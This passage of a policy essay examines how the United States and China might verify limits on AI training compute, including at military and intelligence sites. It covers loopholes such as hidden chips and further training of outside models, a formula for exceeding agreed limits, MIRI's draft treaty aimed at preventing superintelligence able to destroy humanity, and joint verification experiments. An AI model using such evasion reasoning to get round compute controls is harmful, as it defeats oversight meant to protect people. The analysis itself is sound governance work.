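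**Models trained elsewhere.** This is probably the most serious gap, because states already get their models this way. A company could legally train a model with just under 10^27 FLOP and give the armed forces a copy. The armed forces could then use the 20,000 chips to train it with another 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, bringing the total to about 1.25 × 10^27 without either run breaking the limit. A spy agency could do the same with a stolen model.

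These gaps multiply. A rough formula for what the state could achieve, measured in today's FLOP, is

$$C = (N+H)\times r\times t\times 3^{y} + C_0$$

Here *N* is the declared allotment, *H* the number of hidden chips, *r* the speed each chip achieves, *t* the length of the run, *y* the years of algorithmic progress since the limit took effect, and *C*₀ the computing already spent on a model from elsewhere. Adding *C*₀ is crude, since more training doesn't always improve a finished model in proportion. Suppose the state hides 10,000 extra chips, trains for two years and uses methods a year better than those the negotiators assumed. The total is then 1.5 × 2 × 3, or nine, times the original bound, which comes to 2.2 × 10^27 even without a model from elsewhere.

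An agreement could close the last gap by limiting further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues propose a maximum of 10^23 FLOP for models that predate their agreement. The 20,000 chips would reach that limit in three and a half hours, so inspectors couldn't enforce it by counting chips and would have to look at how the chips were being used.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed design without an exemption is a draft agreement written in late 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its purpose is to stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP, whoever does it. A site with 20,000 H100s would exceed that limit in 35 hours.

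None of the main rules exempts armed forces. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Training above 10^22 FLOP, which the 20,000-chip site would reach in 21 minutes, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors after the state had reported all the training code and data. The NSA would probably need a Chinese inspector's permission to adapt a model to intercepted Chinese phone calls.

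In Scher and colleagues' proposal, Article VII allows different checks at sites that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that lighter rules for them might look unfair to other members. But they still require verification that these sites aren't doing dangerous work. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

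As written, that is much stricter than an allotment, because a military would have to accept monitoring or lose the use of its chips. But the voting rules would make it considerably weaker for the United States and China, the two countries with the most chips. They would start as the only members of the governing council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the checks. Each could therefore presumably block an order to switch off one of its own sites.

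The same problem affects inspections of suspected secret sites. A state would have to open such a site within 24 hours, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

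If the council is deadlocked, the draft relies on national intelligence and the threat of retaliation. As a last resort, it lets members sabotage, seize or bomb hardware used for forbidden AI work, and asks other members not to treat such an attack as aggression. This gives armed forces another reason to object to the register, which would give the coordinates of their data centers to a rival that the agreement permits to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union shared similar information under the 1991 START treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. Unlike data centers, however, those weapons could deter an attack on themselves.

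The draft would let the technical body limit the speed of connections between chips, which could suit a classified site better than giving inspectors access to its data. To stay below 10^24 FLOP a year, each linked group could have at most 80 H100s. Their combined memory is 6.4 terabytes, about three times what a trillion-parameter model takes up. Even under MIRI's limit, an agency could therefore keep thousands of chips and run very large models while inspectors checked cables instead of code, but it would have to give up most of its own training.

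### Whether states would agree

Most people who think verification is feasible within a few years expect engineering to solve the secrecy problem. Harack and colleagues thought five years of serious effort might be enough for data centers, and Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five years for chips that can reliably report their own use. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress counts more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies among the supporters.

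Some of the optimism rests on cryptography. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without revealing the data. The United States and China could therefore check each other's compliance with a treaty while keeping their secrets. The idea also has support in China. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data.

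Such proofs could remove the need to install a rival's computers at a classified site. Producing them usually takes far more computing than the work they describe, so for now they are limited to small samples. They can also confirm only what a state's declared chips did, and would not reveal whether it has undeclared chips elsewhere.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also holding back. For military chips, that confidence is the hardest requirement to meet.

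Skeptics doubt that any technical solution would persuade militaries to let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be almost impossible to cover with treaties. Asia Society warns that discussions of AI safety are vulnerable to concerns about access and verification because the two countries are also competing over chips, talent and military applications.

States have sometimes let inspectors into military sites. Soviet governments treated on-site inspection as espionage for decades before they accepted it in the 1980s. International inspectors watched the US Army destroy its chemical weapons at its own depots until the work ended in 2023, though the Army was getting rid of those weapons, while armed forces are rapidly buying AI chips. The historical record suggests that states admit inspectors when they have stopped valuing a weapon or have come to fear an unlimited race more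 than they fear the inspectors, and neither is true of military AI today.

The remaining proposal is to begin with civilian developers. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) offers "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic alternative to a grand bargain. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use the dialogue with China to write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures in case governments ever want them. Companies could report on themselves in the meantime, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification.

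Starting with companies makes sense while they do nearly all large training runs. The one classified American supercomputer with a published chip count, Venado, would need decades to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a civilian limit agreed now would probably cover almost all the training runs that matter. But it would also push work into exempt sites. The Russian biological program shows the risk of opening civilian laboratories first and leaving the military ones for later.

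A civilian-first agreement could reduce that risk by setting the military's chip allotment at the outset and postponing only the question of how the chips are used. Armed forces would have to reveal a number, much less than a treaty would eventually require. If the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army each declared 20,000 chips today and 300,000 two years later, each side would at least know that the other's exempt military computing had become its main program.

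### Testing the methods together

In November 2026, twelve researchers, including some from the United States and some from China, published a Safe AI Forum paper on how the two countries might check each other's AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem of turning a general aim, such as "We develop AI responsibly," into a claim that somebody can check, such as "this site has no more than 20,000 H100s."

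The paper then discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, the first relies on auditors and inspectors who examine records, the second on cryptographic evidence about a computation, and the third on checks on the chips and data centers themselves. The managers of a classified site would probably accept the third most readily and the first least. They might let someone count racks or fit speed limiters to cables, might one day supply a proof about a sample of the work, and would resist an auditor who wanted to read their files.

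Shih and colleagues don't present any of these methods as ready for use. They write that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing. They emphasize research that both sides can trust, because the Chinese government would be as suspicious of a meter designed in California as of an American chip.

The United States and the Soviet Union once did research of this kind at their secret nuclear test sites. In a 1974 treaty, they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from earthquake waves and for years accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. But rock at the main Soviet site carries these waves better than rock at the American site in Nevada, so some permitted tests had looked too large. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists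 set up instruments at its test site and measure an explosion there. The results helped the two governments agree on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

A similar experiment with AI could start with an unclassified cluster in each country. Chinese engineers would attach their meters and network taps to the American cluster, American engineers would do the same in China, and the hosts would try to hide a training run from the visitors. Nobody would learn a military secret, and both governments would find out how often the methods fail. They should move faster than the nuclear negotiators, who needed sixteen years to bring a signed limit into force, because the world's computing capacity increases about fourteenfold in less than three years at the current growth rate.
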